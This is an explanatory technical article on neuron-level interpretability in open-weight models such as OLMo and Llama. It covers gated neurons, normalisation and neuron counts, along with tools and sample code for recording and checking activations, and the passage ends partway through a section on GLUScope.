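# Neuron-level analysis of open-weight language models such as OLMo and Llama: methods, tools and limits

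## What a neuron is in OLMo and Llama models

Neuron-level analysis is a method of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers examine a language model's very small computing units one at a time to learn which text raises or lowers a unit's value, what that value contributes to the model's prediction, and how the prediction changes when they set the value by hand. This requires the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes, so most of the work uses model families with published weights, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The institute also releases OLMo's training data, training code and thousands of checkpoints saved during training, as Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues describe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the family's second generation.

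### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and OLMo 2 7B has one of 100,352. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text. Given the tokens so far, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

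The model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in each of these two models. Every layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The capital of France is", it can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word. The MLP block processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them.

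The attention and MLP blocks each compute a new vector and add it to the one they receive, so at any depth the vector at a given position is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream. If r is the stream after some layer, a the output of the next attention block and m the output of the MLP block after it, the stream one layer later is r + a + m. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, which turns 4,096 numbers into one score per vocabulary entry. Researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its result. Because blocks write by addition, researchers can isolate the exact vector that any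 component added.

### The older kind of neuron

In the original design, the MLP block has two weight matrices. The first, W_in, maps the 4,096 numbers of the stream to a larger number of hidden values. A nonlinear function such as ReLU then acts on each hidden value separately, and the second matrix, W_out, maps the results back to 4,096 numbers. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, taken after the nonlinearity and before W_out.

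A neuron in an older model has one reading vector, w_in, which is its row of W_in, and one writing vector, w_out, which is its column of W_out. The dot product of w_in with the residual stream is large when the stream points in the direction of w_in. ReLU keeps that number if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. GELU, a smoothed version that many models of the GPT-2 period used, behaves similarly, turning 2 into 1.95 and −1 into −0.16. The neuron multiplies w_out by the result and adds the product to the stream. The neuron therefore detects one direction, and its activation is either positive or close to zero.

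### The gated neuron

OLMo and Llama instead use SwiGLU, a variant of the gated linear unit. Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2017 for convolutional networks, and Shazeer, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), put several variants, including SwiGLU, into the transformer's MLP block. Researchers don't yet understand well why SwiGLU works better than the plain design. Shazeer credited the gains to "divine benevolence", a remark repeated in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), a theoretical study of gated layers.

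A gated neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, along with its writing vector w_out. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write x_gate for the dot product of w_gate with the normalised residual stream and x_in for the dot product of w_in with it. With x for the vector that the MLP block receives, the neuron adds to the stream

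Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The first two factors are single numbers, and their product is the neuron's activation. The third is a vector with as many entries as the stream. (Published code often has other names for these parts. "Up" usually means W_in and "down" means W_out, and configuration files list Swish as "silu".)

Swish looks much like ReLU from a distance. For large positive inputs it returns almost the input itself, and for very negative inputs almost zero. In between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 when the input is near −1.3. Since x_in can have either sign as well, a gated neuron has four cases, one for each combination of signs:

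| x_gate | x_in | Swish(x_gate) | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | +5.28 | adds 5.28 × w_out |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts 5.28 × w_out |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | subtracts 0.81 × w_out |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | +0.81 | adds 0.81 × w_out |

In the second row the activation is strongly negative, which could not happen with ReLU. The same neuron can push the model towards a set of tokens in one context and away from them in another. Strong negative activations are common for at least some neurons. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons. One of its examples, a neuron in the last layer of the first-generation OLMo model OLMo-7B-0424, had a positive x_gate with a negative x_in in 67.7% of cases.

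In the last two rows, where the gate is at −1, the neuron still writes about 15% of what it wrote with the gate at 2, but with the opposite sign. With ReLU instead of Swish, it would write nothing. The activation can also be larger than 0.81 when the gate is negative. The gate's negative side gives a factor of at most 0.28 in size, but x_in has no such limit, and at x_gate = −1 an x_in of −30 would give an activation of about +8.1. A gate far below zero does shut the neuron, since the factor at x_gate = −10 is about −0.0005.

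Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the vector that a neuron adds to the stream unchanged. In the first row of the table, this changes x_in from 3 to −3 and the activation from 5.28 to −5.28, but the activation now multiplies −w_out, so the result is the same. The sign of an activation therefore has no meaning by itself, and a statement like "this neuron is negative on French text" is incomplete without the direction of w_out. Reversing the sign of w_gate does change the result. In the same row, x_gate goes from 2 to −2, Swish falls from 1.76 to −0.24, and the activation goes from 5.28 to −0.72.

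Researchers can also classify neurons from the weights alone by comparing the three vectors, for instance by checking whether a neuron writes to the same direction it reads from.

### Where the two families normalise

The formula leaves out a step, normalisation, and OLMo 2 and Llama differ on it. Both use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that its overall size becomes standard, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Llama normalises the stream on the way into each block. So do nearly all the open models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a study of how successive layers interact. The first OLMo models also normalised inputs, with a version of layer normalisation that has no learned gains. OLMo 2 moved the step to the other end of the block. With x as the stream entering a layer, h after attention and h_out after the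 MLP, an OLMo 2 layer computes

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

h_out = h + RMSNorm(MLP(h))

Walsh and colleagues write MLP(x) in the second formula, but the MLP block comes after attention, so its input is h. They moved the normalisation to the outputs because training was more stable in their experiments. The architecture table in *Olmo 3* (2025) shows that the next generation also normalises outputs.

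This difference affects neuron measurements in two ways. First, doubling the length of the residual stream does not change x_gate or x_in in Llama, because the stream is normalised first. In OLMo 2, the same doubling would raise x_gate from 2 to 4, x_in from 3 to 6, and the activation from 5.28 to about 23.6. Second, Llama adds each neuron's contribution to the stream exactly as the formula gives it. OLMo 2 sums the contributions of all the layer's neurons and then rescales the total with RMSNorm, so the size of one neuron's contribution also depends on the activations of the layer's other neurons at that token. Raw activation sizes are therefore not comparable between Llama and OLMo 2, and findings that depend on them may not carry over from one to the other.

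### How many neurons there are

The number of neurons in a model is its number of layers times the width of the hidden layer in its MLP block. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which analysed neurons in six large open models, counts them the same way. Llama-3.1-8B therefore has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. OLMo's figures come from the configuration files that the Allen Institute publishes on Hugging Face. OLMo 2 7B (*OLMo-2-1124-7B / config.json*) and OLMo-7B-0424 both have 32 layers and a hidden width of 11,008, while OLMo 2 32B has 64 layers and a hidden width of 27,648. The figures for the small Llama models come from a table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), and those for the large ones come from Meta's paper.

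| Model | Layers | Stream width | Hidden width | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 32 | 4,096 | 11,008 | 352,256 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 11,008 | 352,256 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 27,648 | 1,769,472 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 3,072 | 8,192 | 229,376 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
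| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

The width of 11,008 gives a gated MLP block about as many weights as an older, ungated one. Older blocks had two matrices and were typically four times as wide as the stream. A gated block has three matrices, so it needs a width of 8/3 times the stream to match. For a stream of 4,096 that comes to 10,923, which Walsh and colleagues rounded up to a multiple of 128 for speed. The rule doesn't hold at every model size. For OLMo 2 32B it gives about 13,700, roughly half the true width, so the configuration file is the safer source.

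Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has three vectors of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 weights in total. The model's 458,752 neurons together have about 5.6 billion weights, roughly 70% of the model.

### Why this coordinate and not another

A vector of hidden values is a point in a high-dimensional space, and different axes can describe the same point. Treating the axes used in the code as special therefore requires an argument. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings as an example where the axes are arbitrary. Applying any invertible matrix M to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that come next, changes the meaning of every coordinate but leaves the model's behaviour identical, so no experiment on that behaviour could show which coordinates were "right".

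The hidden layer of an MLP block does not allow such a rotation, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive the values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), a different output. The same holds for the gated layer, where both Swish and the multiplication by x_in work coordinate by coordinate. Only minor changes leave the layer's output the same, namely reordering the neurons, or multiplying a neuron's w_in by a constant and dividing its w_out by the same constant (the sign flip above is the case where the constant is −1).

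Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for the directions of such a basis. The MLP block's output has no privileged basis, because W_out has mixed all the neurons together into the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, which one can rotate along with all the matrices that touch it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they took them from the hidden layer instead of the MLP output. Earlier work had often used the output coordinates and called them neurons.

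In the idealised architecture, the residual stream has no special axes, but trained models depart from this somewhat. Learned gains in the normalisation steps act on single coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a study of rotations between layers, also cites earlier work in which a privileged basis emerged in the stream. That work attributed the basis to Adam, the usual training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

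### Polysemanticity, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A privileged basis somewhat favors neurons that each represent one concept, but it does not guarantee them. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as legal text and recipes. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe most neurons and other model components as polysemantic.

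One explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A model can use these directions to store extra concepts, with some interference when two of them occur together. This seldom happens if each concept is rare. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network with five features to store in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

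Superposition in the hidden layer makes polysemantic neurons inevitable, since there are more concepts than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out, a model could have exactly as many concepts as neurons and still store them along directions that don't align with individual neurons, so that every neuron helps represent several concepts.

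A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network meant to undo the mixing. It converts a vector of activations from the language model into a longer list of values, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. It then rebuilds the original vector as closely as possible from the few active features. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the SAEs were eight times as wide as their input, so those for the residual stream had 32,768 features for 4,096 coordinates. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. The difference, called the error term, is a part of the model's computation that the features leave out.

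## Choosing a model and recording its activations

The choice of model limits which questions researchers can answer about its neurons. They can answer some questions from the weights alone, but others require running the model on text. A few require the training data, which most developers keep private.

### What different studies need

With the weights alone, a researcher can compare a neuron's reading and writing vectors, or multiply the writing vector, w_out, by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits the neuron raises. A laptop can do this one layer at a time, since the MLP weights of one Llama-3.1-8B layer take up about 352 MB at two bytes per weight.

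To find out what text activates a neuron, a researcher has to run the model and record the neuron's activations. The whole model normally has to fit in memory, which takes about 16 GB for 8 billion weights. Experiments that change an activation also require a way to insert the new value during the run.

Computing gradients requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation estimates how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. A single backward pass computes this for every neuron, whereas changing the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take 458,752 runs per prompt. The backward pass uses extra memory because the software must keep intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

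Researchers can use a model's training text and checkpoints to study how a neuron came to respond to something. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides 12 models for this kind of study, with the OLMo 2 architecture and up to 1 billion weights. They were trained on English Wikipedia, with about 4,000 checkpoints saved. *LMEnt* also labels the people, places and organisations in the text, including indirect mentions, so a search for the Buffalo Bills football team also finds passages that call it "Buffalo" or "the team". Anyone can then look up the training steps in which the text mentioned the team, and a neuron study could check whether a neuron began responding to the team's name soon after those steps. *LMEnt* reports that as training goes on, models learn frequent facts more and also forget them more. The models answered at most 7.4% of a standard set of factual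 questions correctly, against 13.9% for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, so a neuron study may find nothing for rarer facts.

These studies can't be done on a closed model where the user sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The user can see that the model answers "Paris" and how the answer changes when they reword the question. But many different internal computations could produce the same answers, and the user can't switch off part of the model to find out which one it uses.

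| Study | OLMo | Llama | Text-only interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a neuron's weight vectors | yes | yes | no |
| Record or change activations | yes | yes | no |
| Compute gradients for neurons | yes | yes | no |
| Search the model's training text | yes | no | no |
| Follow a neuron through training | yes | no | no |

### OLMo and Meta's models in late 2026

The table's last two rows are the main reason to choose OLMo. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes that most so-called open-source models come as weights only. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, again with data, code and checkpoints. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, Olmo 3 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In December 2025, Ai2 added Olmo 3.1,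 which includes a reasoning model. Ai2 made it by continuing the Olmo 3 model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Because training continued from the same weights, a researcher can compare a given neuron before and after those 21 days.

Ai2 released its newest language models on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could plausibly retrain it on altered data and look for changes in its neurons. But Olmicro's design differs from that of earlier OLMo generations. Only 20% of its layers use full attention, and the other 80% are recurrent, meaning they carry information forward in a running memory instead of looking back at every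 earlier token. Findings about neurons in OLMo 2 may not apply to Olmicro, and code written for OLMo 2 may not run on it.

Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its training data. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-405b-instruct* page lists the model under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License. Meta's recent open-weight models no longer have the Llama name. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 in August. The hosting company DeepInfra describes it as Meta's first open-weight model since Llama 4. Muse Spark Open followed in October. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) offers the weights under a new licence with limited commercial terms, but no training data. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta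 expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

For most neuron-level work, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-weight OLMo models are easier to start with than the new Meta models. They run on one GPU, and researchers have already published neuron results on them that a new study can build on. Muse Spark Open needs a cluster, or at least two very large desktop machines, and it uses only about 5% of its weights for each token, so most of its neurons are not computed for that token.

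### Where to attach the hook

A hook is a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model does its work. PyTorch, the software library that runs most of these models, lets users attach hooks to any named module. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual source of ready-made model code, the MLP block of both Llama and OLMo has three such modules, and they give four places to record:

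| Value | Where it appears | Numbers per token and layer (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| x_gate | output of `gate_proj` | 14,336 |
| x_in | output of `up_proj` | 14,336 |
| Activation (Swish(x_gate) × x_in) | input of `down_proj` | 14,336 |
| MLP output | output of `down_proj` | 4,096 |

Researchers usually record the activation, because it is the number that multiplies w_out. But the activation doesn't show the signs of x_gate and x_in, and the text that makes both positive may be quite different from the text that makes both negative. Recording x_gate and x_in instead takes twice the space, but the researcher can compute the activation from them afterwards. The MLP output has no separate values for individual neurons.

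This code records all three neuron values in one layer of OLMo 2 7B:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "allenai/OLMo-2-1124-7B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="auto").eval()

mlp = model.model.layers[20].mlp
store = {}

def save_output(key):
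    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        store[key] = output.detach()
    return hook

def save_input(module, inputs):
    store["activation"] = inputs[0].detach()

handles = [
    mlp.gate_proj.register_forward_hook(save_output("x_gate")),
    mlp.up_proj.register_forward_hook(save_output("x_in")),
    mlp.down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(save_input),
]

ids = tok("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
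with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(**ids).logits

for h in handles:
    h.remove()
```

Each entry in `store` is now a table with one row per token and 11,008 columns, one for each neuron in the layer. The function attached to `down_proj` could also change a neuron's value by returning an edited copy of its input, which the model would then use in place of the original.

Recording from the wrong hook point rarely causes an error message. For example, Transformers has a built-in option, `output_hidden_states`, which returns the embeddings and the output of each layer, with 4,096 numbers per token, according to Hugging Face's *OLMo3* documentation. These numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher who treats coordinate 500 as "neuron 500" is not studying a neuron. Researchers can catch this mistake by comparing the width of the recorded table with the number of neurons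 per layer.

The same module name can also refer to different operations in different models. In the Llama code, `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the MLP block's input, but in the OLMo 2 code it normalises the attention block's output. A hook that records what an OLMo 2 layer's neurons jointly add to the residual stream has to go after `post_feedforward_layernorm`, not after `down_proj`.

### Checking the recording

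Three quick tests catch most mistakes. The first is to compute Swish(x_gate) × x_in from the recorded values and check that the result matches the recorded activation, apart from rounding.

The second check is to run the same text without hooks and compare the scores for the whole vocabulary with those from the hooked run. Comparing only the top token is too weak a test, since a slightly broken model will still complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

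The last test is to set one neuron's activation to zero and check that the output of `down_proj` changes by exactly the original activation times w_out. If the change is different, the hook is on the wrong module or the code has the wrong neuron number. This test works best in 32-bit precision, since 16-bit rounding can erase a single neuron's contribution.

### TransformerLens

Plain PyTorch hooks work on any model, but the researcher has to learn each model's module names. The library TransformerLens gives the same names to corresponding parts of different models. Its developers used to rewrite every model inside the library, so new models arrived late and any difference from the original code could become a hidden bug. In April, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a version that runs the original Hugging Face model and wraps a common set of hook points around it. At launch it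 covered 48 architectures, including Llama and OLMo, and about 9,000 models. Version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families.

The change most likely to affect results is in how the weights are loaded. By default, the old loader "folded" the learned gains of each normalisation step into the weights applied to its output, and centred some matrices by subtracting averages. The new loader keeps the published weights, and users who want the old processing can call `enable_compatibility_mode`, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

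Folding the gains into the weights changes the weight vectors but not the activations. Suppose a normalised stream has two coordinates, (1, −1), the gains are (2, 0.5) and a neuron's w_gate is (1, 1). Without folding, the gains turn the stream into (2, −0.5), so x_gate is 1.5. With folding, w_gate becomes (2, 0.5) and the stream stays at (1, −1), so x_gate is still 1.5. The cosine similarity between w_gate and another weight vector can change, however. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the neuron's w_out is (1, 0), its similarity to w_gate is 0.71 with the raw weights and 0.97 with the folded ones. Two papers could therefore report different similarities for the same neuron, so a weight-based study should state which version it used.

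OLMo 2 has no gains at the MLP's input, so there is nothing to fold into w_gate or w_in. Centring the writing weights, which subtracts from each writing vector the average of its entries, is wrong for both Llama and OLMo 2. It is harmless only if the next normalisation step removes that average anyway, as LayerNorm does in GPT-2. Llama and OLMo 2 use RMSNorm, which doesn't remove it.

At launch, version 3.0's new loader lacked the old one's option for spreading a model over several GPUs. Larson listed restoring that option and adding support for loading compressed models as work for the following three months. The old loader still works in all 3.x versions, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

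The wrapper also differs from the original first-generation OLMo models. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *olmo module*, it skips a step that caps very large values inside attention. The developers expect this to matter rarely, because the caps are typically above 100. Anyone studying those models can look up the cap in the configuration file and compare the wrapped model's scores with the original's. Moving code between model families can also change what it records. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *olmo2 module*, the same code attached to the hook point `ln2` records the MLP's input in Llama but its rescaled output in OLMo 2.

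### nnsight and remote models

With nnsight, users write ordinary Python that refers to the model's internal values as if the model had already computed them. The library runs that code at the right moments during the forward pass. It can read, edit and take gradients of any value, and version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026. Recording the activations of one layer takes a few lines:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

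model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
with model.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    act = model.model.layers[20].mlp.down_proj.input.save()
```

The setting `remote=True` sends the job to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Users need an access key for NDIF. Without that setting, the same code runs on the user's own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025, *NNsight and NDIF*) designed NNsight and NDIF together so that researchers could study models too large for their own hardware. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the available models. Its weights take up about 810 GB at two bytes each, far more than one GPU can hold. The service can also load other models on request, including training checkpoints.

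When the model runs on a remote server, it's usually better to compute the average or select the neurons of interest there and `save()` only the result. Llama-3.1-405B produces 13.4 MB of activations per token, so saving all of them for a 1,000-token document would mean downloading 13.4 GB.

Institutions can also run the NDIF server themselves. By default, it has no authentication and runs the code it receives in the same process as the model. This suits a researcher working alone, but the developers tell operators to set up access control before anyone else can reach it.

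### Fast inference engines

vLLM is one of the most popular open-source inference engines, which are programs built to run models quickly. Companies use these engines to serve many users, and their speed also appeals to researchers. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a research plugin for vLLM, reports how long several tools took to generate 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-weight model while recording one layer of the residual stream. The plugin was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. Its developers had tuned it on the machines they used for the test, and they tested nnsight 0.6.3. In a provisional trial, an improved nnsight matched the plugin on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

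However, these tools mostly don't record neuron values. vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. vLLM has had its own recording feature since version 0.18.0, which saves the residual stream at chosen layers for prompt tokens but not generated ones. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the developers built it mainly for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Neuron values can't be computed from the saved stream without running part of the model again, because an attention block comes between one layer's output and the next layer's MLP.

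DMI, another add-on, comes closer to recording neuron activations. The DMI paper, *Beyond Hidden States*, compares it with vLLM's own feature on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. DMI also recorded the input and output of every MLP block, for generated tokens as well as the prompt, and collected about 13 times as much data as vLLM's feature. Multiplying an MLP's input by the gate and up matrices gives x_gate and x_in, which are enough to recover the neuron activations. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents an IBM plugin that can change activations as well as read them. None of these tools replaces Transformers or nnsight for computing gradients, because serving engines run only the forward pass.

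Engines also get some of their speed by fusing operations, which means running several steps in one GPU program without storing the values in between. vLLM joins `gate_proj` and `up_proj` into a single matrix, so hooks written for the separate modules don't work. A hook on the joint module receives 28,672 values per token for Llama-3.1-8B, the gates first and then the x_in values. Fused attention programs never store the table of how strongly each token attends to the others, so neither DMI nor vLLM's feature can record it without changing that code. A neuron study may need the table if it also traces how information reached the neuron, but otherwise it can do without it.

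When several GPUs share each layer, vLLM-Lens records the residual stream from only one of them, because they all hold the same copy. Each GPU computes only some of the layer's neurons, however, so a researcher who extended the plugin to neurons but still recorded from one GPU would miss the rest without warning. With four GPUs, three quarters of the layer's neurons would be missing.

The same weights can give slightly different values in Transformers and vLLM, and Schmitt-Ulms mentions such mismatches as a source of bugs. A study that finds its neurons in one program and tests them in the other should first compare the values from both on the same text.

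### How much to store

Storing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons at two bytes per value takes 917,504 bytes per token, or about 0.92 MB. For 20 million tokens, a modest amount of text for a language model, that is 18.4 TB. Keeping x_gate and x_in separately would double the total.

| What to keep for 20 million tokens of Llama-3.1-8B | Size |
|---|---|
| x_gate and x_in for all neurons | 36.7 TB |
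| Activations of all neurons | 18.4 TB |
| Inputs of all MLP blocks | 5.2 TB |
| Activations of one layer | 573 GB |
| 100 highest and 100 lowest activations of each neuron | 0.73 GB |

Computing the activations takes less time than storing them. A forward pass requires roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, so running 20 million tokens through a model with 8 billion weights needs about 3.2 × 10^17 operations. A GPU sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for data-centre hardware running efficient code, would finish in about 13 minutes. Writing the 18.4 TB of activations to a disk at 2 GB per second would take about another two and a half hours.

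Studies therefore usually store summaries of the activations. As the program processes the text, it updates each neuron's mean, spread and frequency of each sign combination. It also keeps a short list of each neuron's most extreme activations and their positions in the text. The table's last row allows eight bytes per entry, four for the value and four for the position. When a neuron looks interesting, the researcher reruns the model on only the passages where the listed activations occurred to get the full values. Websites for browsing neurons rely on such lists.

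Researchers who save only summaries of the activations may have to run the model on all the text again to answer a new question. For example, if they kept only the highest activations, they would need another pass to learn what a neuron does at moderate or strongly negative values. The running totals also need 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a total that grows by one each time stops there and the average comes out far too low.

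### Start tokens, padding and quantisation

Some errors come from the model's input. Llama 3's tokenizer normally puts a start token before the text, and the model saw that token throughout training. OLMo 3's default configuration lists none. In many models, the first position has far larger values in the residual stream than any other, and later tokens attend heavily to it. If a researcher leaves out Llama's start token, the first word of the text takes that position, and its activations reflect its position more than its meaning. Applying a chat format and then tokenizing the result can produce two start tokens in a row. Printing the first few token IDs of a prompt reveals both mistakes. Many studies leave the first position out of their averages and lists of top examples.

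Padding causes a similar problem. Programs that process several texts at once add dummy tokens to the shorter ones. The model computes activations for these tokens too, and the hooks record them. Unless the code excludes those positions, a neuron's average depends on how much the texts vary in length, and its top examples may include padding.

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Hugging Face's documentation for OLMo 3 includes an example that loads the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which would shrink a 7-billion-weight model from about 14 GB to about 4 GB. Four bits allow only 16 values within each small group of weights, so nearly every weight changes slightly, and so does every x_gate and x_in. Strong activations will probably remain strong, but an x_gate or x_in close to zero may change sign, which would put the neuron in a different sign combination.

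Researchers who download a ready-made version of a model may not notice that it is quantised. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers with about 1 TB of memory in total, but the model would take up 1.6 TB at 16 bits per weight, so the desktop setup must use a lower precision. Researchers can study a quantised model in its own right, but if they want their findings to hold for the original, they should record both versions' activations on the same sample of text and check that the neurons of interest behave alike.

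## Finding the text that activates a neuron

The most direct way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run the model on a lot of text and read the passages where the neuron's activation is largest. If the strongest activations all fall on country names, the neuron probably detects country names, at least some of the time. The method needs no labelled data and covers every neuron in a model at once. But the strongest activations are a tiny and unusual part of what a neuron does, and many wrong descriptions of neurons come from relying on them.

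### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a corpus. For OLMo, the obvious choice is a sample of its training text. Llama's training text is not public, so the researcher has to use a public web corpus instead. As the model runs on the corpus, a program saves the few passages that activate each neuron most strongly and counts how often the neuron fires.

A gated neuron needs more than one list of examples, because its activation is positive whether x_gate and x_in are both positive or both negative. The code below keeps a separate list and count for each sign combination in one layer of OLMo 2 7B. It takes tables of x_gate and x_in for one text, with a row per token and a column per neuron.

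```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

K, N = 16, 11008                                # list length, neurons
signs = [(1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1), (-1, -1)]    # of x_gate and x_in
count = {s: torch.zeros(N, dtype=torch.long) for s in signs}
size = {s: torch.zeros(K, N) for s in signs}
text = {s: torch.full((K, N), -1) for s in signs}

def add_text(text_id, x_gate, x_in):
    x_gate, x_in = x_gate.float().cpu(), x_in.float().cpu()
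    act = (F.silu(x_gate) * x_in).abs()
    for s in signs:
        here = (x_gate.sign() == s[0]) & (x_in.sign() == s[1])
        count[s] += here.sum(0)
        best = (act * here).max(0).values       # one entry per text
        sizes = torch.cat([size[s], best[None]])
        ids = torch.cat([text[s], torch.full((1, N), text_id)])
        size[s], keep = sizes.topk(K, dim=0)
        text[s] = ids.gather(0, keep)
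```

Each text can enter a list only once. Otherwise a document that repeats one phrase two hundred times could fill the whole list.

The researcher then reruns the listed texts, colours each token by its activation and looks for what the strongest tokens have in common. Any pattern they find is a hypothesis they can test on new text. If a neuron seems to respond to "once" when "again" comes next, they can write down what they expect for "once upon a time" and "yet", then run the model on both. An automated method, Neuron to Graph, replaces tokens in the top examples to find which ones the activation depends on. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) presents a website that includes Neuron to Graph's results.

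### GLUScope

GLUScope applies the procedure to every neuron of OLMo-7B-0424. Gerstner and Schütze drew 45,734 texts at random from Dolma, the model's training corpus, and cut each off after 1,024 tokens, which left slightly more than 20 million tokens. For each neuron, they recorded how often each sign combination occurred. Within each combination, they kept the average and the 16 most extreme examples of four quantities: x_gate, Swish(x_gate), x_in and the activation, for a total of 256 examples per neuron.

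Listing both x_gate and Swish(x_gate) is redundant for positive gates, because Swish(x_gate) rises with x_gate. The two lists differ for negative gates, because Swish is lowest when x_gate is near −1.3, not when it is most negative.

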